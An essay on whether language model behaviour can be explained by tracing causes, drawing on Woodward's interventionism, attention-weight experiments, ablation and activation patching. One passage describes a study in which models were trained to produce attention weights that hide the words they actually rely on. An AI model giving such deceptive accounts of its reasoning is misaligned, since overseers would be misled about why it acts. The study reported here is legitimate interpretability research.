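# Whether the behaviour of large language models can be explained by tracing causes through their parts

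## Causal explanation and the parts of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Its builders choose the program's general form but do not write the rules it follows. Instead, an automatic procedure called training adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until it predicts text well. The builders can inspect every one of those numbers but usually cannot say why the model gave one answer rather than another. The question is whether someone could find out by tracing causes, working back from the answer through the parts of the model that produced it.

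Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, argued that nobody can explain the behaviour of modern language models by tracing causes through their parts. They took their standard of explanation from the philosopher James Woodward. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, also build on Woodward, but they think his kind of explanation is a promising way to understand these systems. This section therefore sets out Woodward's standard first, and then describes the language models to which both sides apply it.

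### What counts as an intervention

Woodward's account starts from the idea that causes are things people could use to change their effects. Suppose a car leaves the road on a bend at 50 miles an hour. Citing the speed explains the crash because it lets someone work out what would have happened at 20. Woodward calls this answering a "what-if-things-had-been-different question", and he requires every causal explanation to do it. The crash counterfactually depends on the speed, meaning that it would not have happened if the speed had been sufficiently different. Speed is a variable, which in this account means anything that can take at least two values.

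A correlation between two variables does not show whether one depends on the other in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the example of a barometer. Low air pressure causes both low readings and storms, so a low reading helps predict a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks this difference with a "do" operator. The probability of a storm given a low reading, P(storm | low), is higher than the ordinary probability of a storm, P(storm), while the probability given that someone has set the reading low, P(storm | do(low)), is equal to P(storm).

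Setting a variable by hand can still mislead. An experimenter might glance at the weather and push the needle to match, and then the needle and the storms would go on agreeing. Or take a drug trial in which swallowing a pill makes patients expect to get better, and the expectation helps them recover while the drug does nothing. Woodward and his fellow philosopher Christopher Hitchcock wrote their conditions to shut out such cases. For a change I to count as an intervention on X with respect to Y:

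1. I alone must fix the value of X, cutting X off from its usual causes.
2. I must not affect Y by a route that skips X. (The pill trial fails here.)
3. Nothing that brings about I may itself affect Y by a route that skips X. (The experimenter who checks the weather fails here.)
4. I must leave every other cause of Y as it was, apart from those that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

A change that meets these conditions is a surgical intervention, so if Y changes, it changes because X did. A fat-handed intervention also changes the outcome by a route that bypasses its target. Giving the pill is fat-handed with respect to recovery, since it changes both what is in the patient's blood and what the patient expects. Researchers therefore give the other group a dummy pill. The intervention is still fat-handed, but both groups now have the expectation, so the difference between them reflects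 the drug.

The fourth condition requires only that the causes of Y that X does not affect stay fixed. Anything downstream of X can change, and must change if X has effects.

An intervention needs a coherent description and a well-grounded theory of what would follow from it, but nobody has to be able to carry it out. For example, the moon's gravity causes the tides, but the only physical ways of moving the moon may involve another massive body, which would itself pull on the oceans. Every available intervention could then be fat-handed, meaning that it would also affect the tides by a route other than the moon's pull. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward answers that we can use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would do if the moon's pull alone were different, and that this is enough to vindicate the causal claim.

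It is less clear what to conclude when no suitable intervention is possible, because Woodward seems to have held two views. In *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, Baumgartner found that if no suitable intervention on X is possible, Woodward's wording makes "X causes Y" false in his 2003 book but ill-defined in a 2008 paper. Baumgartner adds a milder reading of the later view, on which the claim may be true but Woodward's framework cannot assess it. If surgical interventions on some part of a language model were impossible, the first view would imply that the part has no effect on the output, the second that the question has no meaning, and the milder reading only that another method is needed.

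### Direct and total effects

One variable can influence another by several routes at once, so "the effect of A on C" may mean more than one thing. Take a system with two rules:

B = 3A

C = 2A + B

A starts at 1, which makes B equal to 3 and C equal to 5. Changing A to 2 and letting everything else follow raises B to 6 and C to 10, so the total effect of the change on C is 5.

If we set A to 2 again but use a second intervention to hold B at 3, C is 4 + 3 = 7, a rise of only 2. This is the direct effect, the part that does not pass through B. The other 3 came through B.

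Both numbers are correct, but they measure different effects, and a test for one can miss the other entirely. If the second rule were C = B − 3A, the two routes would cancel, so raising A would have no total effect on C, though with B held fixed each unit of A would lower C by 3. Geneticists face a similar problem when disabling a gene causes a backup gene to switch on. The trait survives, and a careless experimenter concludes that the main gene was idle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a remedy that combines interventions, in which the experimenter holds the backup gene inactive, then varies the main gene and watches the trait.

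In the example with 2A + B, the direct and indirect parts add up to the total effect because the rules only multiply by constants and add. If C were A multiplied by B, the direct effect of raising A from 1 to 2 would be 3 with B held at 3 and 6 with B held at 6. Effects in such systems depend on the background values, so anyone reporting an effect has to state them. Language models contain many operations that make effects depend on background values in this way.

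Suppose instead that D affects E and E affects H in a chain, with no other connection, by the rules E = 2D and H = E + 1. Raising D from 1 to 2 raises E from 2 to 4 and H from 3 to 5. But if we hold E at 2, H stays at 3 whatever the value of D. The direct effect of D on H is zero because D affects H only through E. D still matters to H, just as the first domino in a row matters to the fall of the last, even though gluing the middle one to the table would stop the first from toppling the last.

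A causal chain here is a series of variables, each of which depends counterfactually on the one before. To test a chain from D through E to H, researchers can change D and see whether E responds, then set E and see whether H responds. It is also useful to change D while leaving E free and see whether H responds, because D might move E only slightly while H responds only to large changes in E.

Whether a cause is direct also depends on which variables the investigator includes. On Woodward's definition, X is a direct cause of Y relative to a set of variables if some possible intervention on X changes Y while all the other variables in the set stay fixed. If the investigator removes E from the set, D becomes a direct cause of H, even though only the description's level of detail has changed and nothing in the world has.

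### What a mechanism adds

The leaves of a Mimosa plant fold when touched. "The touch caused the folding" is a causal explanation, and it answers a what-if question by implying that the leaves would not have folded without the touch. But it doesn't describe what happens inside the plant. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, use the Mimosa to show what a mechanistic explanation adds. Certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure in those cells drops, and their tissue collapses. They follow the philosopher Carl Craver in defining mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they exhibit the phenomenon to be explained". The entities are the parts, the activities are what the parts do, and the organisation is the arrangement and order in which they do it.

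Most philosophers in this field hold that the parts do not cause the behaviour of the whole. The collapsing tissue, for example, is part of the folding and does not cause it as a separate, later event. This is a problem for interventions, because nobody can change the whole without changing some of its parts. An intervention on the whole is therefore "fat-handed" across levels, meaning that it also changes things other than its target.

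The demand for parts, activities and organisation rules out some easy explanations of neural networks. Millière and Buckner point out that a language model could in principle be described completely and correctly as one enormous mathematical function, but they think this description would be useless for explaining what the network does in a given context. Saying that the model "just predicts the next word" fails for a similar reason, since both descriptions restate the behaviour without identifying which parts do what.

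The word "mechanistic" has since taken on much broader meanings. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, identified four uses of "mechanistic interpretability", a term that the researcher Chris Olah coined. The narrowest covers only research that finds causal mechanisms between a network's input and output, while the broadest covers any research on interpreting AI systems. Only the narrowest use bears on whether causes can be traced, and some researchers want to narrow it further by requiring a complete causal pathway from the input, through the intermediate steps, to the output.

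### Inside a transformer

Nearly all recent language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. In Millière and Buckner's example, "camembert" might become "cam", "emb" and "ert". The model stores a vector, which is a list of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary, and it then looks up the vector for each token in the text.

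From then on, the model keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. It passes this vector through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it without overwriting the old contents. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers have used in many interpretability experiments, has 12 layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. Current models are much larger but follow the same general plan.

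Each layer normally has two kinds of component. The first is the attention head, which carries information from one position to another. Each layer has several heads (12 in the small GPT-2). A head computes three vectors at each position, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the query at the current position with the key at every position it can draw on. In a text-generating model, these are the current position and those before it. The head then rescales the results into positive numbers that sum to one, called attention weights, and uses them to take a weighted average of the value vectors. After one more multiplication, the model adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on one earlier token, most of what it adds comes from that token's position.

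The second kind of component is the feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a non-linear function that lets positive sums through and largely suppresses negative ones. The result determines how much of that neuron's output vector is added to the stream.

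After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits to probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If "Paris" scores 2 higher than "Rome", it is about 7.4 times as probable, since e² ≈ 7.4. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Experimenters often measure the effect of an intervention as a change in the gap between two logits, because this can detect effects too small to change which token is chosen.

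*Induction heads* are an example of a mechanism in a language model. Given the sequence ABABA, a language model tends to predict B. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, certain attention heads locate an earlier occurrence of A, and other heads work with them to attend to the token that came after it. This mechanism has parts (heads in different layers), activities (matching and copying) and an organisation. By the strictest standard, the explanation is still incomplete, because it does not show how the model identifies the sequence as a repeating pair or how attending to the earlier B leads to a prediction of B.

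Because of the residual stream, the causal structure of the A, B and C example occurs many times in a transformer. The output of a head in an early layer stays in the stream to the end, where it contributes directly to the logits. Every later layer also takes that output as part of its input, so it affects what those layers add to the stream. Each head therefore has a direct effect and a total effect on the model's output, and these can differ in size or even in sign.

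A last distinction is between weights and activations. Weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The largest version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, has 70 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Activations are numbers the model computes each time it processes a text. Changing a weight changes the model's behaviour on every text whose processing uses that weight, while changing an activation affects only the current run. Researchers mostly set activations, for instance by copying in the value from another run (activation patching). Despite their name, attention weights, the quantities in dispute in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, are activations, because they depend on the input.

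### Superposition and the choice of variables

Tracing causes through a system requires first choosing variables, and interventionism gives little guidance on how to choose them. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that the theory accepts almost anything with two possible values as a variable, however contrived. A poor choice can leave an intervention poorly defined. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, gives the example of total cholesterol and heart disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of two main components, one that protects the heart and one that harms it. If a trial sets patients' total to a medium level, it is still unclear what was done to them, because the same total can come from very different mixtures.

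The obvious variables in a language model are its neurons. They are discrete and easy to find, and an experimenter can set them to any value. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the same neuron might be active for both legal language and recipes. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe this as a core problem for research on single neurons, and note that the concepts can also combine in ways that make them hard to separate.

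The leading explanation is superposition. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for one property of the text, such as being in French. A space with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles, and one with 768 dimensions has room for 768. A model can use far more properties than that, and since few of them are present in any one text, it can represent them with directions that overlap somewhat. For example, three features can lie in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart, and the strength of each can be read by projecting the activation onto its direction. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A neuron that suppresses negative values removes the two false readings. When the first and second features are both present at strength 1, each reads only ½, because each partly cancels the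 other. If an experimenter then deletes the first feature by removing everything along its direction, its reading falls to 0 as intended, but the reading of the second rises from ½ to ¾. The intervention is therefore fat-handed with respect to anything that depends on the second feature. In a large model, any two features can overlap much less than in this example, but each has many more features to overlap with.

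This leaves the investigator to choose between an intervention that is precise and one that a person can interpret. Setting a neuron to 4 is a definite act, and the model's arithmetic fixes everything that follows from it, but "this neuron was at 4" may not correspond to anything a person could recognise as a reason for the output. "The text is in French" is such a reason, but an instruction to make that feature stronger or weaker is ambiguous in much the way that an instruction to lower total cholesterol is, because many different patterns of activation could count as the change and they may have different effects downstream.

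## The argument that causal chains cannot be traced

Grimsley and colleagues built their argument on three 2019 papers about attention weights. Many researchers at the time used these weights as ready-made explanations. They shaded each word by the weight the model gave it and treated the darkest words as the reasons for the model's answer. The inventors of attention had designed it to make models more accurate and had not claimed that people could read the weights this way.

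### The experiments on attention weights

The models in these papers were much simpler than today's language models. Most were classifiers, which choose a label such as "positive" or "negative" for a whole text, and they typically had a single attention layer near the end. Before that layer, an encoder turned each word into a vector called a hidden state. This encoder was usually a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text in order and carries information along, so each word's hidden state also reflected the words around it. The attention layer gave every hidden state a weight, and the output layer computed the label from the weighted average.

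In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, different weights should have produced a different prediction. In their first test, they shuffled the weights among the words of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even when the model had put most of its weight on very few words.

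They then searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but leave the output almost the same (within 0.01, for classifiers). They measured the difference between two sets of weights on a scale from 0, for identical sets, to about 0.69, for sets with no overlap, and the search often came close to the maximum. In one example, a model gave a scathing film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with a large weight on the word "waste". With adversarial weights that emphasised "was" instead, the output was still 0.01. Scrambling the weights for this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

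One exception was a model that read hospital discharge summaries and judged whether the patient had diabetes. When it judged that a patient did, changing its attention weights usually changed the output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few telling words decide such cases, so shifting attention away from them removes the model's evidence.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights instead of moving them. In models that sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes, they set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Removing the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, as one would expect if large weights mark important words. But in roughly 84 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision.

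Serrano and Smith also removed attention weights from largest to smallest until the decision changed. They often had to remove a large share, sometimes more than 90 per cent. They then tried ordering the weights by gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each weight. In every model with an encoder, cases where the gradient order changed the decision sooner outnumbered cases where the size order did by at least 1.6 to 1. The size of a weight was therefore a poor guide to how much the decision depended on it.

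The encoder seems to be part of the reason. Decisions changed much sooner when Serrano and Smith used an encoder that mixed only neighbouring words, and even sooner when they used none. They concluded that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few informative words across the hidden states of many others.

An example shows how this can make the weights unimportant. Suppose a text has three words, and the output layer would score their hidden states 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 if it received each one alone. Attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an average score of 2.00, which the model converts to a probability of 0.881. If the first and third words swap weights, the average is 1.93 and the probability is 0.873, which is close enough to pass Jain and Wallace's test for an unchanged prediction. Now suppose the encoder had left all the evidence in the first word, with scores of 6, 0 and 0.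 The same swap would lower the average from 4.8 to 0.6, and the probability from 0.992 to 0.646.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied mainly to Jain and Wallace. They first checked whether the models needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. On two news datasets, these versions did almost as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", so such tasks cannot settle the dispute.

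Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to how Jain and Wallace had found their alternative weights. In an ordinary model, the attention layer and the encoder learn together, and the attention layer computes the weights from the encoder's hidden states. Jain and Wallace had instead picked new weights separately for each text, without computing them from the hidden states. The film reviews averaged 179 words and the model reduced each one to a single number, so Wiegreffe and Pinter were not surprised that other weights gave the same number.

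They instead trained a complete second model to match the first model's outputs while moving its attention weights away from the first model's. A single set of parameters had to do this for every text. On four datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as the originals, and their outputs differed from the originals' by only 0.014 to 0.036 on average. The attention weights differed by 0.41 to 0.51 on the scale whose maximum is 0.69. Alternative weights therefore existed, but they were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found one text at a time.

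Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the alternative weights were as informative as the originals. They trained a simple model that processed each word in isolation, using attention weights imposed from outside. The table shows their results as F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Original model, learned weights | Original model, equal weights | Word-by-word model, learned weights | Word-by-word model, adversarial weights |
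|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The adversarial weights were much less useful than the learned ones on every task except anaemia. The learned weights evidently carry some information about which words matter, even if the original model could have reached the same answers without it. Adversarial weights may also be specific to classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different attention weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

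### From attention weights to whole models

Grimsley and colleagues accept that these experiments are attempts at causal reasoning of Woodward's kind, since each one changes a variable and observes the output. They also defend the adversarial weights against one complaint. Weight on the word "was" may look like an absurd reason for calling a review negative, but a causal relationship can be real without being intuitive. Their own objection is that the experiments are not surgical, and that no experiment on such a network could be. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

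1. A causal explanation must show how the outcome counterfactually depends on its causes, and only surgical interventions can establish this.
2. An intervention is surgical only if all the variables it does not target stay fixed.
3. The variables in a deep network depend on one another in such complex ways that nobody can change one and hold all the others fixed. The attention layer, for example, takes its input from a long series of earlier calculations.
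4. Therefore nobody can trace a causal chain through a language model "at the level of complexity in modern NLP" (natural language processing, the field that builds such models).

Grimsley and colleagues call explanations that mistake attention weights for causes "causal fake news", and they think such explanations can have serious consequences. A person rejected by an algorithm may work to change things that make no difference to its decision. Courts may enforce anti-discrimination law based on a false understanding of the model, and developers may waste effort on the wrong repairs.

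In the abstract, Grimsley and colleagues claim only that attention layers over text cannot provide causal explanations, but later they say that the "deep" structure of current models in general prevents causal explanation by manipulating parts. The 2019 experiments offer little support for the broader claim, because they changed one kind of variable in small classifiers. Serrano and Smith tested only the final attention layer of each model, and warned that other forms of attention, including the form that transformers use, might behave differently. The conclusion about whole models therefore depends on the second and third premises, about what an intervention requires and what a network permits.

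Grimsley and colleagues' second argument would apply even if surgical interventions were possible. They suggest that a successful explanation may have to present a system of causal relations that a human can grasp. If so, explanation becomes impossible once a causal chain contains more relations than the person receiving it could, in principle, keep track of. They note that neural models can have hundreds of millions of parameters. Serrano and Smith had raised a similar concern about their own results, that an explanation requiring someone to consider hundreds of words at once would not make a model transparent, even if every word mattered.

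If the first argument is right, researchers cannot discover the causal relations in a network, whereas the second allows that they might discover all of them and still be unable to explain the model to anyone. The second argument depends on how much detail an explanation needs, because researchers can describe the same chain with fewer variables. Whether people can follow causal accounts of large models is partly an empirical question, and the 2019 experiments did not test it.

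Grimsley and colleagues derive two options from the first argument. One is that Woodward's theory does not apply to experiments on attention, so they pose no problem for it. Researchers would then have to say what makes neural networks different from the other systems of interacting quantities that the theory handles well. The other is that the theory does apply, and nobody can establish a causal link between attention and the output because surgical interventions are lacking. Grimsley and colleagues choose the second option and recommend explanations that do not cite causes.

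Both options assume that surgical interventions on attention are unavailable. A third option is to keep Woodward's theory and reject that assumption. Whether this is reasonable depends on what his conditions require and on what Jain and Wallace did to their models.

### Variables on the path

The second premise is stricter than Woodward's fourth condition, which lets the variables on the path from the target to the outcome change. Grimsley and colleagues require all non-target variables to stay fixed.

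The difference matters for their main illustration, a diagram in which D can affect H only through other variables. They point out that if an experimenter holds all those variables fixed, changing D will not change H, and they conclude that surgical intervention cannot explain how D and H are related. But holding the other variables fixed tests only for a direct effect. In the earlier chain from D through E to H, H did respond to D once E was free to change. The diagram therefore shows only that D is not a direct cause of H, and D could still be an indirect cause. *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, a review of the book in which Woodward sets out his theory, draws the same distinction for a network of neurons, where one neuron is a "total cause" of another's firing without being a direct cause of it.

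If the second premise were correct, it would rule out far more than explanations of neural networks. A causal chain has intermediate links by definition, so nobody could trace one. Drug trials would fail too, because a drug cures a patient by changing things inside the body, and no trial holds those things fixed.

The word "invariant" may have contributed to the problem. Grimsley and colleagues use it for a variable that an experimenter holds constant. In the review's account of Woodward, it describes a relationship that stays the same when someone changes the values of its variables. The rule E = 2D in the earlier chain would be invariant if it still held after an intervention on D, so someone looking for this kind of invariance needs D and E to vary.

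This second sense of the word suggests a better version of the argument. The relationship between attention weights and the output might change so much between texts that there is no stable rule. Jain and Wallace's diabetes model partly fits this description, since its output was sensitive to the weights for one group of patients and much less so for the other. But Woodward's framework, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, already defines such effects relative to background conditions. An explanation can therefore be causal even if it holds for only one text, or one kind of text.

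The first premise is also stricter than Woodward's account. Grimsley and colleagues hold that a successful explanation must come from actual surgical interventions, whereas Woodward requires only a well-grounded prediction of what an intervention would do, as in the case of the moon and the tides. In a neural network, anyone with the model's parameters can make that prediction by calculating the output that would follow from a given set of attention weights and hidden states.

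### Whether the 2019 experiments were surgical

Jain and Wallace ran the models with the new weights, so they did not need a hypothetical calculation of this kind. The encoder computed the hidden states, the attention layer computed its weights, and the output layer produced a prediction. The program then replaced those weights and ran the output layer again. They note that the hidden states did not change in either the scrambling or the adversarial search.

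This intervention meets Woodward's conditions, with the attention weights as the target and the prediction as the outcome. The experimenters' program overrode the attention layer and alone determined the new weights (condition 1). These weights could affect the prediction only by changing the weighted average of the hidden states, so the intervention acted only through the target (condition 2). The other causes of the prediction, the hidden states and the output layer's parameters, did not change (condition 4).

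Condition 3 needs more care, because nothing that brings about the intervention may affect the outcome by another route. The adversarial search used the hidden states to choose its weights, and the hidden states also affect the prediction directly. The experimenter who looks at the weather before pushing the barometer needle has a similar problem, and goes wrong because the weather changes from day to day and the needle follows it. Jain and Wallace, however, compared two sets of weights for the same text with the same hidden states, so the hidden states could not explain any difference between the predictions. They could also have written down the adversarial weights and typed them in a year later, with the same result.

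Grimsley and colleagues are right that "there is more at work than attention" in these models. The earlier layers influence the attention weights and also supply the hidden states that the weights multiply, so observing that a word has a high weight does not show what the weight does. But this is a reason to intervene on the weights, as Jain and Wallace did. They kept the hidden states and replaced the weights, which separated the contribution of the weights from that of everything upstream.

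Grimsley and colleagues regard Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply to Jain and Wallace as an implicit version of their own argument. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the components that normally compute them, but Woodward's first condition requires that detachment. Wiegreffe and Pinter's own adversary was a separately trained model, whose hidden states could differ from the original's along with its attention weights. Training a second model is therefore a fat-handed intervention on attention weights, and less suitable than detaching them. It is better suited to testing whether a trained network could produce such different weights by itself and still give similar answers.

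If the experiments were surgical, their results are evidence about causes. For the scathing review, moving the weight from "waste" to "was" had almost no effect on the prediction, given the hidden states for that text. The attention weights could still have affected the prediction, because on Woodward's account a variable is a cause if some intervention on it changes the outcome, and Jain and Wallace's adversarial search specifically looked for interventions that would not. Similarly, a car that leaves the road at 50 miles an hour might also have done so at 48, but its speed was still a cause of the crash. The diabetes cases, and the many decisions that changed once Serrano and Smith had removed enough weights, show that the output sometimes depends on attention.

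### Weights the trained model would not produce

Even so, the adversarial weights may describe a state that the trained model would never enter. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that such weights may be unlikely given the attention layer's own parameters. Pruthi and colleagues (2019) go further in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, arguing that nobody would ever see these weights and mistake them for an explanation, since the model does not produce them.

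Serrano and Smith designed their experiment to avoid a related problem. When they set some weights to zero, they rescaled the remaining ones. Otherwise, the weighted average would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never occurred in training, and the model's response might have revealed little about its usual behaviour.

An intervention can be surgical even if it puts the model in an unusual state, because Woodward's conditions concern how a change reaches the outcome and don't limit how strange the new value may be. But an unusual state can make the result less useful as an explanation. For example, a model's response to a pattern of attention that no review would produce may reveal little about why it classified a review as negative. How often interventions on larger models create such states, and how much this distorts the results, are separate and partly empirical questions.

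The worry also does little to support reading attention weights as reasons. Pruthi and colleagues trained models whose own attention weights were misleading. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes how their method lowered the weights on certain words even though the models demonstrably relied on them. The models produced these weights in normal operation, so nobody can dismiss them as artificial. The case against treating attention weights alone as an explanation is therefore much stronger than the case against tracing causes, and part of the evidence for it comes from interventions.

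In their survey of the debate, Bastings and Filippova also summarised the argument of Grimsley and colleagues. According to their summary, attention by definition cannot be an explanation if explanations must be causal, because nobody can intervene on attention while keeping all the other variables the same. They did not challenge that reason or compare it with Woodward's conditions. Their own case against attention was more practical. Most researchers who used attention weights as explanations wanted to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and other methods address that directly by taking the whole computation into account. Attention weights apply at one point in the computation, where the vector for one word may already contain information from others. They therefore recommended input saliency methods, which score each input word by its influence on the output.

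One of these methods, occlusion, blanks out a word and measures how much the output changes. This intervenes on the input and may change almost everything the model computes afterwards. By the second premise of Grimsley and colleagues, the intervention would not be surgical, so their argument would rule out occlusion along with attention. Woodward's conditions allow it, because the later computations lie on the path from the word to the output. However, Bastings and Filippova warn that a text with a word blanked out may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output might change for that reason and not because the word was important.

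## The view that any part of a model can be set exactly

Jain and Wallace overwrote attention weights in small classifiers, and the same procedure works for every activation in a transformer. Anyone with the model's weights has a complete description of the arithmetic that turns a text into logits. A researcher can run the program as far as layer 5, replace the output of one attention head with other numbers, and let the program compute the rest. The researcher can rerun the same text with a different replacement, or with none, as often as needed.

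Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that an experimenter can run the same text through a language model under two conditions and observe both outcomes, which is impossible with a patient in a medical trial. If a patient takes drug A, nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient on drug B, so trials compare groups of patients and estimate an average effect.

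### Woodward's conditions in a transformer

Take the output of that head in layer 5 as the target, and the gap between two logits as the outcome. Woodward's four conditions then become requirements that a programmer can check:

1. *The intervention alone fixes the target.* The program discards the numbers that the head computed and stores the replacement, so earlier layers no longer influence the target.
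2. *The intervention has no route to the outcome that skips the target.* The program changes nothing else, so any change in the logits must start from those numbers.
3. *Nothing that brings about the intervention has such a route either.* The replacement often comes from a run on another text, but only the copied numbers enter the new run.
4. *Other causes off the path stay as they were.* The earlier layers and the other heads in layer 5 do the same arithmetic on the same text, so they give the same values, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware.

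Researchers can even meet the stricter requirement of Grimsley and colleagues, that every variable except the target stays fixed. To test for a direct effect, they store all the activations from a normal run, change the target, and write the stored values back into every other component. The variables depend on one another in complex ways, but the program can override any of those dependencies. The third premise of Grimsley and colleagues, that nobody can change one variable in a deep network while holding the others fixed, is therefore false for a network that runs as software.

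Researchers can set an activation to an exact value without knowing what it means, because superposition lets one activation help represent several features. Setting the value also doesn't show whether the model would ever reach the new state by itself.

### Millière and Buckner's defence

Millière and Buckner do not discuss Grimsley and colleagues. They defend interventions by arguing that the alternatives are too weak. A model might do well on a behavioural test because it has memorised the answers. In probing, another alternative, researchers train a small separate classifier to predict some property of the text from the model's activations. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and reading them from the ripples. Someone with a good enough instrument might work out the letters, but this would not show that the pond represents the word they spell.

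On one account, a pattern of activations represents something if it meets three criteria. The pattern must carry information about that thing, it must influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and the model must be able to misrepresent the thing. Probing tests only the first criterion, and testing the second requires an intervention.

People who hold this view cite Othello-GPT as an example. It is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers used probes to find directions in its activations that indicated whether each square was empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When they pushed the activations for an empty square towards "current player's", the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The model was therefore using the information the probes had detected.

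Millière and Buckner conclude that such techniques offer a degree of control that neuroscientists cannot currently hope for with brains. They also list limits: the methods usually require access to the weights, which many companies keep private; many need a lot of computing power; and they can produce convincing but spurious interpretations. The third limit is more serious for causal explanation than the first two, which are practical, because a perfectly executed intervention can still lead to a wrong account of what the component does.

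### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Later layers still take input from that component, so the researcher has to choose a substitute. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many texts, and resample ablation uses its output on some other text.

The choice can change the result. Suppose a component outputs 12 on the text being studied, and a later neuron subtracts 9 from this and outputs 3. If its input is below 9, the neuron outputs zero.

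| Substitute | Component's output | Neuron's output | Apparent effect of the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 3 | – |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean over many texts | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Value from another text | 11 | 2 | 1 |

Each number correctly answers a different what-if question, so researchers need to say which substitute they used.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) regard mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a set of texts, as slightly more principled than zero ablation, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. Later components may also rely on the average value as a constant. Mean ablation keeps whatever the texts have in common and removes what varies between them. If every text contains a name at a certain position, for example, the average can still indicate that a name is there without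 indicating which one. In most situations, however, they recommend copying activations from a second, carefully chosen prompt, because this lets the researcher decide what differs between the two prompts and tends to keep the model closer to its normal states.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with three runs:

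1. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations. The model outputs "Paris".
2. The researcher runs it on "The capital of Germany is", and it outputs "Berlin".
3. The researcher runs the Germany prompt again, but replaces one component's activation with the stored value from the France run.

Suppose the logit for "Paris" is 4 higher than the logit for "Berlin" in the first run, 4 lower in the second and 2 higher in the third. The patch has then moved the gap by 6, which is 75 per cent of the difference of 8 between the first two runs. The researcher repeats the third run for each component of interest and compares the results.

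The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian translation finds components that deal with the language. Neither experiment would find a component that responds the same way to both prompts in its pair, even if the answer depended on that component.

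The direction of the copying matters too. If "Paris" is the behaviour to explain, copying from the France run into the Germany run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore it. Copying from the Germany run into the France run corrupts the component, and tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree, using a component C that depends on two others, A and B:

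| How C works | Restore only A in a corrupted run | Corrupt only A in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C does not recover | C fails |
| C needs either A or B | C recovers | C still works |

In the first case, a researcher who only restores components would miss A. In the second, a researcher who only corrupts them would miss A, just as the geneticist who disables a gene that has a backup would miss what the gene does.

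A component can also pass the sufficiency test because its value already includes the results of earlier components. In another of their examples, an imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its stored value was computed from both words. Restoring the head alone does not, because the neuron still receives the wrong second word. Corrupting the head breaks the behaviour, so the head is necessary but not sufficient.

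The measure of a patch's success can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers, but they warn that a patch that only damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like a recovery. They advise checking the two answers separately.

### Direct and indirect effects

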